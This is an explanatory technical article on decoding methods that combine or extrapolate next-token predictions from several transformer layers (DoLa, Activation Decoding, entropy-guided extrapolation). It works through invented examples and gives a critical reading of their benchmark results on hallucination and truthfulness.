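# Decoding methods that combine or extrapolate the predictions of many transformer layers

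## Reading a prediction from every layer, and the DoLa method of 2023

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

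$$p(x)=\frac{e^{\mathrm{logit}(x)}}{\sum_{w} e^{\mathrm{logit}(w)}}$$

A decoding method is the rule that picks the next token from the model's scores for the possible tokens. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, takes the most probable token. Models often produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A different decoding rule is an easy remedy to try because it doesn't change the trained network. Since 2023, several research groups have built decoding rules that also take predictions from one or more intermediate layers and use the change across layers to correct the final scores.

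### The early-layer readout

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all of these models, is a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a model that much of the early work used, has 32 of them. At each position in the text the network keeps a long vector, the hidden state. A layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it on:

$$h_{j+1}=h_j+F_j(h_j)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce the list of logits.

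An early-layer readout applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state of an intermediate layer, which gives a full next-token prediction from that layer. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens. The final logits are a readout of the intermediate hidden state plus all the updates from later layers, and the early readout sets those later updates to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). Repeating the readout at every layer gives each token a sequence of logits, called its logit trajectory.

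Some evidence suggests that the intermediate layers are worth reading. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images. Simple classifiers recovered almost everything about the image from the best hidden layer, whereas the top two final logits held mainly information relevant to the answer. The paper also cites earlier work in which some layers held the true answer while the model gave a false one.

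The readout is crude, however, especially in the low layers. Training fits the output matrix to vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may encode information differently. Belrose and colleagues compared hidden states across a network and found that the encoding drifts with depth and often changes sharply just before the end. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, no interpretable prediction appeared before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The readouts also systematically favour certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family.

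Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score of a candidate answer stayed flat up to about the middle of the network and depended mostly on the answer's length in tokens. Sun's readout omits the final normalisation, which may explain part of that flatness.

One repair is the tuned lens. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a small linear map (a matrix and a constant vector) that converts the hidden state into a form suited to the output matrix, so that the readout matches the model's final distribution. The repaired readouts had much less bias and predicted text better. But the maps must be trained for every model, and they are trained to match the model's final prediction even when that prediction is wrong. DoLa uses the plain readout. It isn't obvious that a method which depends on differences between layers would benefit from early readouts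 trained to resemble the last one.

### DoLa, step by step

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adapts contrastive decoding, which scores a token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one. DoLa replaces the small model with an early layer of the large model.

As an example, suppose a 32-layer model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to name the capital of British Columbia. The answer is Victoria, but Vancouver is larger and more famous.

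| | Vancouver | Victoria | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit at layer 30 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit at layer 31 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit at layer 32 (last) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Probability at layer 30 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Probability at layer 31 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Probability at layer 32 (last) | 0.548 | 0.449 | 0.004 |
| DoLa score, last layer against layer 30 | −0.43 | +1.37 | removed |

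Greedy decoding answers Vancouver. Victoria has been catching up fast, but the network ends before it gets there.

DoLa's first step is to choose the premature layer, the earlier layer it will contrast with the last one. It takes the layer whose readout differs most from the final distribution, and the measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That quantity rests on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

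$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example it rises from 0.52 at layer 30 to 0.71 at layer 32 (with natural logarithms), because a clear lead turns into a close race. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of two distributions *p* and *q* is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

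$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Its value between layer 30 and the last layer is 0.078, compared with 0.019 for layer 31, so DoLa selects layer 30. The 2023 implementation would have skipped layer 31 anyway, since it considered only even-numbered layers. DoLa repeats this selection for every token the model generates.

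The second step is a subtraction. Write *N* for the last layer, *M* for the premature one, and *q* for the probabilities each of them gives:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\log q_N(x)-\log q_M(x)$$

Victoria gets log(0.449/0.114) = +1.37 and Vancouver log(0.548/0.844) = −0.43. A last softmax over these two scores gives Victoria about 86 per cent.

This kind of subtraction can favor very improbable tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has gained a factor of a thousand and would outscore every sensible candidate. DoLa therefore uses a filter from contrastive decoding that allows only tokens with at least a fraction α of the top token's final-layer probability. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1. In the example, the threshold is 0.055, so Toronto, at 0.004, is excluded.

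The filter also protects easy predictions. When a token already has a high probability in the early layers, that probability hardly changes with depth, so its DoLa score is near zero. Without the filter, any token whose probability rises with depth could overtake it. But if the top token holds more than about 91 per cent of the final probability, no other token could pass the filter even with all the remaining probability, so DoLa chooses the same token as greedy decoding.

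For long generations Chuang and colleagues added a penalty on repeated tokens, having noticed that the contrast sometimes made the model repeat itself.

Among tokens that pass the filter, the subtraction ranks them by how much their logits grew between layer *M* and the last layer, not by their final scores alone. Each layer's softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Victoria's logit grew by 2.8 and Vancouver's by 1.0, so Victoria ranks higher.

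### The assumption behind the subtraction

DoLa therefore assumes that the correct token gains more probability with depth than plausible alternatives do. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, where Seattle stays probable throughout the network and Olympia becomes more probable in the upper layers.

The DoLa paper also gives broader evidence about where LLaMA-7B changes its predictions. While the model was writing that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, the predictions read from earlier layers differed strongly from the final output at the name and the date, even in high layers. For words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the difference had almost vanished by the middle of the network. A count over about 3,250 examples of labelled text showed a similar pattern. For ordinary tokens, the layer whose prediction differed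 most from the last layer's was the word embedding (layer 0, before any processing) 75 per cent of the time. For tokens in names of people, places and organisations, the figure was 35 per cent, and more than half the time the layer that differed most was much higher.

This supports the claim that the model's predictions of names and dates keep changing until the late layers. It does not establish that the late changes go towards the truth, and DoLa's arithmetic is the same whether or not they do. If the invented model produced the same logits when asked for the *largest city* in British Columbia, DoLa would change a correct answer, Vancouver, to a wrong one, Victoria. Only benchmarks can show whether DoLa's good changes outnumber its bad ones.

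### The benchmarks

The most common test in this literature is *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The questions target what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that are likely because the training text contains them. This makes the benchmark an odd match for DoLa, which its inventors say cannot correct misinformation that the model picked up in training. DoLa can improve a model's answers on TruthfulQA only if the model has learned the correct answers as well as the misconceptions.

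In the multiple-choice version the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator computes the probability of each reference answer separately, as a continuation of the question, and derives three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the designated best answer gets a higher score than every false answer.
- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, after normalising over all true and false ones, averaged over questions.
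- MC3 is the share of true answers that score above every false answer, again averaged over questions.

Descriptions of MC2 differ slightly. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines it as above, while *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) describes a different quantity, the number of questions on which the true answers outweigh the false ones.

MC2 depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, which matters for every method of this kind. It exponentiates the scores, so doubling them all changes MC2 but not MC1 or MC3, which depend only on order. Sun multiplied the scores of his own method by 300 before computing MC2. DoLa's scores are differences of log-probabilities, and without a final softmax they are not themselves log-probabilities, so an MC2 computed from them is hard to compare with an ordinary model's.

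In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer of a sentence or two, and judges rate it. Lin and colleagues used human judges and also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as a substitute. On answers from models it had not seen, the substitute agreed with the human verdicts 90 to 96 per cent of the time. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. Papers therefore report the share of answers judged both true and informative. They write this score as %T\*I or %True\*Info, although it isn't the product of the two percentages. In 2021 a human participant scored 87 per cent on this measure, and the best GPT-3 setup scored 21 per cent.

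*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The benchmark's makers replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false option. They found very similar results on the old and new versions, which suggests that models had not exploited the flaw much. They were worried that models could pick the odd one out, but a model must read all the options together to do this, so the shortcut isn't available under the probability scoring used in the DoLa literature.

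The FACTOR benchmark tests longer text. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, using passages from Wikipedia (2,994 examples) and Reuters news (1,036). For each passage, a language model wrote three false versions of the next sentence, each a small edit of the original. The model being tested passes an example if it gives the true sentence a higher log-probability per token than any of the false ones.

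Two other benchmarks require reasoning. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't state the intermediate steps needed to answer them. Answering the question in the title, for example, requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. The standard solutions take two to eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

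TriviaQA and Natural Questions are simpler tests of recall. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classes both as purely factual and gives as an example a question about which US government department Alan Greenspan headed from 1987 to 2006. Natural Questions consists of questions that real users asked.

### What DoLa achieved in 2023, and where it is weak

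Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of the first LLaMA model. These models have long been superseded, so the TruthfulQA results are a historical baseline. Each cell in the table gives the percentage under ordinary decoding, then under DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
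| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa's main result was a gain of 12 to 17 points on the open-ended score, a large effect for a method with no training. The improvement in truthfulness depends on the measure, though. MC1 improved clearly on the smallest model and barely changed on the others. MC2 rose much more, but much of that gain comes from omitting the softmax after the subtraction, which Chuang and colleagues did for the multiple-choice test because it gave better scores. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B reaches 52.2 on MC2 instead of 63.8, which removes half of the gain over ordinary decoding, while MC1 changes by 0.3 points.

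LLaMA-33B had the largest open-ended improvement, but its share of true answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. The improvement came from a larger share of informative answers, because the model answered "I have no comment" 8 per cent of the time instead of 38. On the other three sizes, the share of true answers rose by 4 to 12 points.

The effects on other benchmarks were smaller. FACTOR accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points and StrategyQA accuracy by 1 to 4. On GSM8K, the three larger models gained 1 to 3 points and the smallest lost a little. GPT-2 Medium, with 335 million parameters, dropped from 41.0 to 22.2 on the news part of FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that a model this small has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ usefully. The 2023 results don't clearly hold for newer models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sun found that DoLa raised MC2 from 0.59 to 0.68 but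 lowered MC1 from 0.41 to 0.38.

One weakness of DoLa is that it compares only two points on each logit trajectory and discards the rest, which later methods try to use. In the invented example, layer 31 does not affect the result, though it would have helped to show whether Victoria's rise was steady or a single jump.

Das and colleagues object that DoLa uses the last layer both as the prediction to correct and as the reference for choosing the premature layer, even though the last layer may be unreliable in exactly the cases that matter. The candidate filter also depends on the last layer. In the example, if Victoria's final logit had been below 3.7, with Vancouver's still at 6.0, the filter would have removed the right answer before the contrast could favour it.

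Choosing the premature layer by divergence gave mixed results in Chuang and colleagues' own appendix, where they compared it with using a fixed layer picked on validation data. The fixed layer did better in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR and clearly better on TruthfulQA for the two smaller models, but choosing a layer for each token was better on StrategyQA and nearly always on GSM8K. Some rule for choosing the layer does seem necessary, because a random layer did worse than ordinary decoding on the three larger models, but it is less clear that picking the layer with the largest divergence is the right rule.

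DoLa uses the divergence to choose a layer only from within a preselected range. Chuang and colleagues split the network into two to four ranges and selected one for each task by its score on labelled examples. They used the top range for TruthfulQA at every model size, and the bottom range, where the readouts are least trustworthy, for FACTOR, GSM8K and StrategyQA. Their explanation is that short answers consist mostly of key facts, while long sentences contain many tokens that need no correction. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They had no validation set for a test of open-ended chat, so they used the range that had worked for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

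## March 2024: weighting tokens by how sharply the prompt activates them

DoLa uses the layers' hidden states only at the last position of the text, where the model predicts the next token. In *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of a correct answer in the hidden states of all the prompt tokens. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, a model that has learned the fact may already encode "Apple" in its hidden state at "Music". They found that a few prompt positions tend to activate a correct answer strongly while the rest barely do, whereas the activation of a wrong answer is spread more evenly. They call this concentration in-context sharpness, and their decoding rule, Activation Decoding, favours tokens that have it.

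Activation Decoding measures sharpness as an entropy over the positions of the prompt, with the layer and candidate token fixed. The entropy in DoLa's divergence is instead computed over the vocabulary. *PruneCD* (2025), a paper on a later decoding method, and a figure caption in the Activation Decoding paper both wrongly describe Activation Decoding's measure as entropy "across intermediate layers". Entropy over layers is a separate idea, from February 2025.

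### From activations to an adjusted score

The method starts by choosing one layer, the "informative layer" *l*. At every prompt position *i* it multiplies that layer's hidden state by the output matrix *W* and applies softmax. The activation of a candidate token *v* at position *i* is the probability that *v* receives:

$$s(i,v)=\mathrm{softmax}(W x_i^{l})_v$$

This is an early-layer readout at each prompt position, except that the formula leaves out the final normalisation. A second softmax turns the candidate's activations into a distribution over the *t* positions of the prompt, and the entropy of that distribution measures how flat it is:

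$$\tilde P(i\mid v)=\frac{e^{s(i,v)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{t}e^{s(m,v)}}\qquad E(v)=-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\tilde P(i\mid v)\log \tilde P(i\mid v)$$

The last step lowers the final-layer probability of tokens with high entropy:

$$P'(v)\propto e^{-\lambda E(v)}P(v)$$

This adjustment applies only to tokens that pass the candidate filter, which uses the same threshold of 0.1 as DoLa. The strength λ lies between 0 and 1, and both λ and the layer need tuning. On TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues chose layer 26 of 32 and λ = 0.5 for the 7B version of LLaMA-2-chat, layer 34 and λ = 0.8 for the 13B, and layer 70 and λ = 1.0 for the 70B.

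The entropy does not depend on the text the model has generated so far, so the method can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary before generation starts. Each token's factor therefore stays the same throughout the answer.

### A small example

Take the question from the DoLa example, shortened to a prompt of four tokens, and suppose the chosen layer gives these activations:

| | British | Columbia | capital | : |
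|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of Victoria | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Activation of Vancouver | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Victoria, distribution over positions | 0.184 | 0.409 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Vancouver, distribution over positions | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Vancouver's entropy is log 4 = 1.386, the highest possible with four positions, and Victoria's is 1.325. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.516 for Victoria and 0.500 for Vancouver, so Victoria's is 3 per cent larger. If the final layer gave Vancouver 50 per cent and Victoria 49, this would be enough to rank Victoria first. With the probabilities from the DoLa example, 54.8 per cent for Vancouver and 44.9 for Victoria, Vancouver still ranks first.

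The effect is this small because the method applies softmax twice. The activations are already probabilities, so their exponentials all lie between 1 and 2.72, and very uneven activations still become a fairly even distribution. The formulas imply that, with λ no higher than 1, the adjustment can change the odds between two tokens by at most about 13 per cent. In a prompt of a hundred tokens, a candidate with activation 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else would gain only about 1 per cent over one with equal activation at every position. Chen and colleagues considered another normalisation that separates tokens more sharply, but found it too sensitive during decoding and used it only for figures.

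The experiments may not have followed these formulas. The paper's pseudocode skips the second softmax and sums −*s* log *s* over the raw activations. That gives 0.639 for Victoria and 1.138 for Vancouver, a 28 per cent advantage for Victoria, which wins even when it starts at 44.9 per cent. But the sum no longer measures concentration. A token with no activation anywhere scores 0, better than Victoria, whereas under the formulas the same token counts as perfectly flat and gets the largest penalty. The pseudocode's larger adjustments would more easily explain some of the reported results, such as a halving of refusals, though this is a guess.

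### Does sharpness separate right answers from wrong ones?

The evidence comes from one model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and one dataset, CounterFact, which pairs short factual prompts with a true answer and a false one. Chen and colleagues first looked only at the last token of the prompt's subject ("Music" in "Beats Music"). They counted an answer as activated if it ranked among the top 50 tokens at that position in layer 26. In a sample of 364 answers judged by hand, 81 per cent of the correct answers and 24 per cent of the wrong ones were activated.

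In a second sample of 1,025 answers, where every wrong answer was the false one supplied by the dataset, the figures were 63 and 37 per cent. The results table counts 700 correct and 325 wrong answers, but the appendix reverses these counts. If the appendix were right, the wrong answers would be the more activated ones. The table is more plausible, since a model should produce the true answer more often than one particular false one.

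The test of entropy over all prompt positions used this second sample and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true answer gets a better score than a randomly picked false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy reached 0.76 at layer 28 and 0.75 at layer 26, which is better than guessing but still puts about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

For decoding, it matters more how much entropy adds to the model's own probability. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.73 on the second sample and from 0.72 to 0.74 on the hand-judged one, while DoLa's adjusted scores reached 0.69 and 0.72 on the same samples. The final probability therefore seems to already contain much of the information that sharpness gives about an answer.

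### When the prompt doesn't support the answer

The method makes most sense when the prompt contains a word closely tied to the answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is which sense the condition hyposmia affects, and the token "Hyposmia" strongly activates "Smell". If no prompt position activates the right answer, the formulas give it the maximum entropy, just as they do for an irrelevant token. This probably happens when the model has to work out the answer, such as the result of a calculation. Any candidate that the prompt activates sharply, true or false, then gains on the right answer.

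Sharpness also doesn't reflect which fact the question asks for if the word that specifies it comes later. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Columbia" can't depend on a later word such as "capital". If "Columbia" activates Victoria, it does so just as strongly when the next words ask for the largest city. The method can then fail in the same way as DoLa, by favouring an associated token over the correct one.

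Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair errors in the training data or outdated facts, because it assumes that the prompt's hidden states contain the true answer but the model fails to output it. They also often saw methods of this kind introduce new errors while correcting old ones.

### TruthfulQA: more answers, and more false ones

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-chat models from 2023, which newer models have since replaced. Each cell gives the percentage under greedy decoding, then under Activation Decoding.

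| Model | True | Informative | Truthful and informative | Refusals | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.9 → 63.2 | 92.8 → 95.8 | 55.8 → 59.1 | 12.7 → 9.7 | 33.5 → 33.0 |
| 13B | 66.5 → 64.3 | 91.1 → 98.0 | 57.5 → 62.3 | 13.6 → 5.5 | 35.3 → 34.1 |
| 70B | 68.8 → 65.7 | 78.3 → 90.0 | 47.1 → 55.7 | 30.0 → 15.7 | 37.3 → 38.1 |

The gain of up to 8.6 points that the abstract claims is in the 70B model's truthful-and-informative score. Its share of true answers fell by 3.1 points. As with DoLa on LLaMA-33B, the two results are compatible because a refusal counts as true but uninformative.

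For the 70B model, the percentages imply that the share of informative answers rose by 11.7 percentage points over greedy decoding, with true answers accounting for 8.6 points and false ones for 3.1. So the model attempted more questions and got most of the extra ones right, but it also made more false statements. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a false answer is compared with a refusal.

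DoLa's truthful-and-informative scores in the same test were 58.5, 60.0 and 54.3, slightly lower than Activation Decoding's at every model size. On the two larger models, however, DoLa raised the share of true answers to 68.1 and 71.8 per cent.

The multiple-choice scores hardly moved. On the base LLaMA-2-7B model, MC1 was 28.5 under ordinary decoding, 29.0 with layer 24 and 28.3 with layer 26, so the choice of layer determined whether the score rose or fell. Ranking the answers by entropy alone raised MC2 from 43.4 to 61.1 but lowered MC1 to 27.1. Part of the MC2 gain may be due to that metric's sensitivity to the scale of the scores, but scale can't explain the whole change, because MC3, which depends only on the order of the answers, rose by 12 points.

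Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, repeated the open-ended test on the 7B chat model for comparison with their own method. They used a different judge because OpenAI no longer supported fine-tuning the older one. Truth fell from 58.4 to 55.1 per cent, informativeness rose from 80.5 to 90.5, and the combined score rose from 39.4 to 46.0. This confirms the trade-off, but DoLa did better in their test, with a combined score of 49.0.

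### Question answering and the combination with DoLa

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the multi-step questions in HotpotQA. The table gives exact-match scores. For the last column, they chose λ and the layer using TruthfulQA instead of the dataset being tested.

| Model and dataset | Greedy | DoLa | Activation Decoding | Both | Activation Decoding, tuned on TruthfulQA |
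|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 23.8 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
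| 70B, HotpotQA | 30.2 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| 70B, Natural Questions | 40.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 42.3 |

Activation Decoding beat greedy decoding by 0.9 to 2.9 points and DoLa by 0.1 to 2.1. The largest gain, on HotpotQA with the 7B model, is the least certain, because Chen and colleagues' March 2024 version gives the score as 21.0 instead of 22.5. With settings from TruthfulQA, Activation Decoding improved the 7B model by only 0.3 to 0.6 points and scored below DoLa on all three datasets. The two larger models kept most of their gains, except on HotpotQA.

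The paper's larger claimed gains in question answering, up to 4.8 points, are in F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, the 70B model's F1 rose by 4.8 points, but its exact match rose by only 0.9. F1 can't be lower than exact match under the usual definitions, yet it often is here (68.4 against 73.3 for that model under greedy decoding). The paper must therefore use a more lenient form of exact match, perhaps one that accepts the reference anywhere in a longer answer. If so, much of the F1 gain may come from more concise answers rather than more correct ones.

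Combining Activation Decoding with DoLa added little. In Chen and colleagues' table, the combination beats Activation Decoding alone in three of nine cases, by at most 0.2 points, and does worse in five, although they write that it matches or beats the better of the two methods. On TruthfulQA, it helped the 7B model slightly and hurt the other two.

The tuned settings also fit poorly with the idea that the useful signal comes from intermediate layers. According to the documentation for the released code, hkust-nlp's *Activation_Decoding*, the layer chosen for the 7B model was 32, the last one, on all three question-answering datasets. At that layer, an activation is the model's ordinary next-token prediction at an earlier point in the prompt.

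Tests by other groups gave mixed results outside question answering. On FACTOR, Wu and colleagues found that Activation Decoding raised the 7B chat model's accuracy on Wikipedia passages from 57.0 to 60.6 per cent but lowered it from 64.7 to 51.3 on news and from 64.8 to 58.5 on a third set, Expert. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, compared Activation Decoding with ordinary decoding on nine measures. It was slightly better on seven with LLaMA-2-7B, though not on GSM8K, and worse on all nine with LLaMA-3-8B, by 1 to 5 points. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and Li and colleagues don't give the layer or λ they used, so poor settings may explain some of the losses on the newer model.

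## April 2024: extrapolating token probabilities past the last layer

DoLa and Activation Decoding both reweight the last layer's probabilities. Das and colleagues, most of them at Tencent AI Lab, suspected that those probabilities are sometimes still changing when the network ends. If a token's probability is still rising relative to the others, a deeper network might have ranked that token first. Adding real layers would be expensive, so their method fits a straight line to the token's probability over the last few layers and extends it to estimate the probability at a virtual layer past the end. Like DoLa, it then contrasts the result with an earlier layer, but it chooses that layer by its entropy instead of its distance from the last layer. The method dates from April 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared at COLING in January 2025.

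### The extrapolation, step by step

The paper's name for the procedure is logit extrapolation, but its pseudocode works with probabilities. For each new token of the text, the method goes through these steps:

1. It measures how far the prediction moved in the last layer and in the layer before that, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It extrapolates only if the relative difference between the two movements exceeds a threshold τ:

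$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(p_N,p_{N-1})-\mathrm{JSD}(p_{N-1},p_{N-2})}{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{N-1},p_{N-2})}\right|>\tau$$

2. It takes the *k* most probable tokens and collects their probabilities from a window of layers that ends at the last one.
3. It discards any token whose probability doesn't move in a single direction, up or down, through the whole window.
4. For each remaining token it fits a least-squares line that predicts probability from layer number.
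5. It reads each line at the virtual layer and puts this value in place of the token's final probability. If the new value would push the token out of the top *k*, the token keeps its old probability.

For LLaMA-7B, Das and colleagues fitted the lines over layers 23 to 32 and extrapolated them to layer 35. For the three larger models, they fitted the lines over the last ten layers and extrapolated five layers past the final one. A ten-layer window makes the third step strict, because one small dip in probability disqualifies a token.

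The following example shows the arithmetic, using the question about the capital of British Columbia. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) used the same question to illustrate a later method. The probabilities are the invented ones from the DoLa example, and the window has three layers instead of ten.

| | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 (last) | Line read at layer 33 |
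|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 0.114 | 0.265 | 0.449 | 0.610 |
| Vancouver | 0.844 | 0.721 | 0.548 | 0.408 |

With three equally spaced layers, the slope of the line is half the change from the first to the last, so Victoria's probability rises by 0.167 per layer. The line passes through Victoria's average, 0.276, at layer 31 and reaches 0.610 at layer 33, so Victoria now leads before any contrast. Subtracting the log-probabilities at layer 30 widens the gap, giving Victoria a score of +1.68 and Vancouver −0.73, compared with +1.37 and −0.43 under DoLa.

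In this example, however, the trigger would not fire at the threshold of 0.3 that Das and colleagues used for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. The divergence is 0.022 between layers 30 and 31 and 0.019 between layers 31 and 32, a change of only 12 per cent. The trigger and the straight line seem to suit different cases. A straight line is a good guide when a token's probability changes at a steady pace, but the trigger fires when the pace changes. This includes sudden slowing, which may only mean that the prediction has settled. In experiments on LLaMA-7B, the trigger fired for about 10 per cent of tokens on TruthfulQA, 5 per cent on GSM8K and under 2 per cent on FACTOR and StrategyQA.

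Linear extrapolation can also give values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. At layer 37, five layers past the end, the same lines would give Victoria 1.28 and Vancouver −0.18. The fifth step would then restore Vancouver's old probability of 0.548, so a token whose probability falls very steeply can end up with a higher probability than a token whose probability falls gently. Lines fitted over ten layers are usually flatter, which makes such cases rarer, but extrapolating too far can still lower accuracy. When Das and colleagues tried virtual layers up to nine past the end on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, accuracy rose at first, peaked at about five, and then dropped quickly. They attribute the drop to unwanted tokens among the top *k* that the extrapolation lifts to first place.

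### How extrapolation relates to contrast

DoLa's subtraction is itself close to an extrapolation. Take a token's logit at the premature layer, *z*<sub>M</sub>, and at the last layer, *z*<sub>N</sub>, and draw a line through the two points. If the line continues past the end by *t* times the distance between the two layers, it gives

$$z_N+t\,(z_N-z_M)$$

As *t* grows, the second term dominates, so the extrapolation ranks tokens by how much their logits grew, as DoLa does. DoLa therefore ranks the candidates like a two-point extrapolation to a layer very far past the last one. Das and colleagues' method extrapolates once with the fitted lines and then, in effect, again with the subtraction.

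Sharma and colleagues (2024) used a two-point extrapolation at about the same time. According to *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025), Sharma and colleagues found that certain capabilities are concentrated in the late layers, and extrapolated from an intermediate layer and the last one to improve sentiment classification. *DeLTa* itself fits lines to logits over many layers.

### Choosing the contrast layer by entropy

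Das and colleagues choose the contrast layer by the entropy of each candidate layer's prediction, without comparing it to the last layer. They use the layer with the lowest entropy for prompts they call open-ended and the layer with the highest for factual prompts. In the British Columbia example, layer 30 has an entropy of 0.52 and layer 31 has 0.64, so the minimum rule would pick layer 30, as DoLa did, and the maximum rule would pick layer 31. Victoria ranks first either way, but its lead over Vancouver is 2.40 with layer 30 and 1.40 with layer 31.

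A layer with low entropy strongly favours a few tokens, so subtracting its log-probabilities penalises those tokens heavily. This helps if the layer favours a misconception and hurts if it favours the right answer. A layer with very high entropy gives all tokens similar probabilities, so the subtraction changes every token's score by nearly the same amount and barely affects the ranking. The maximum rule is in this sense more cautious, although the distributions from real early layers are rarely flat enough for the subtraction to have no effect.

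An analysis of LLaMA-7B on 100 prompts sampled from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions motivated the two rules. On TruthfulQA, the entropy changed faster from layer to layer near the top of the network, relative to its level, while on the other two datasets the model's predictions seemed to settle earlier. From this, Das and colleagues hypothesize that the upper layers are overconfident on TruthfulQA and that probabilities start moving towards the truth only late, after a layer of low entropy. The entropy curves alone don't establish this, because they measure how certain the model is, not whether its predictions are moving towards the right answer.

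The method cannot detect whether a prompt is open-ended. Das and colleagues labelled all of TruthfulQA open-ended and every other benchmark factual, including the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Their example of an open-ended question is whether mastering a sport makes you smarter in school. But Rashtchian and Juan quote another TruthfulQA question, what colour chartreuse is, which looks as factual as the questions in TriviaQA.

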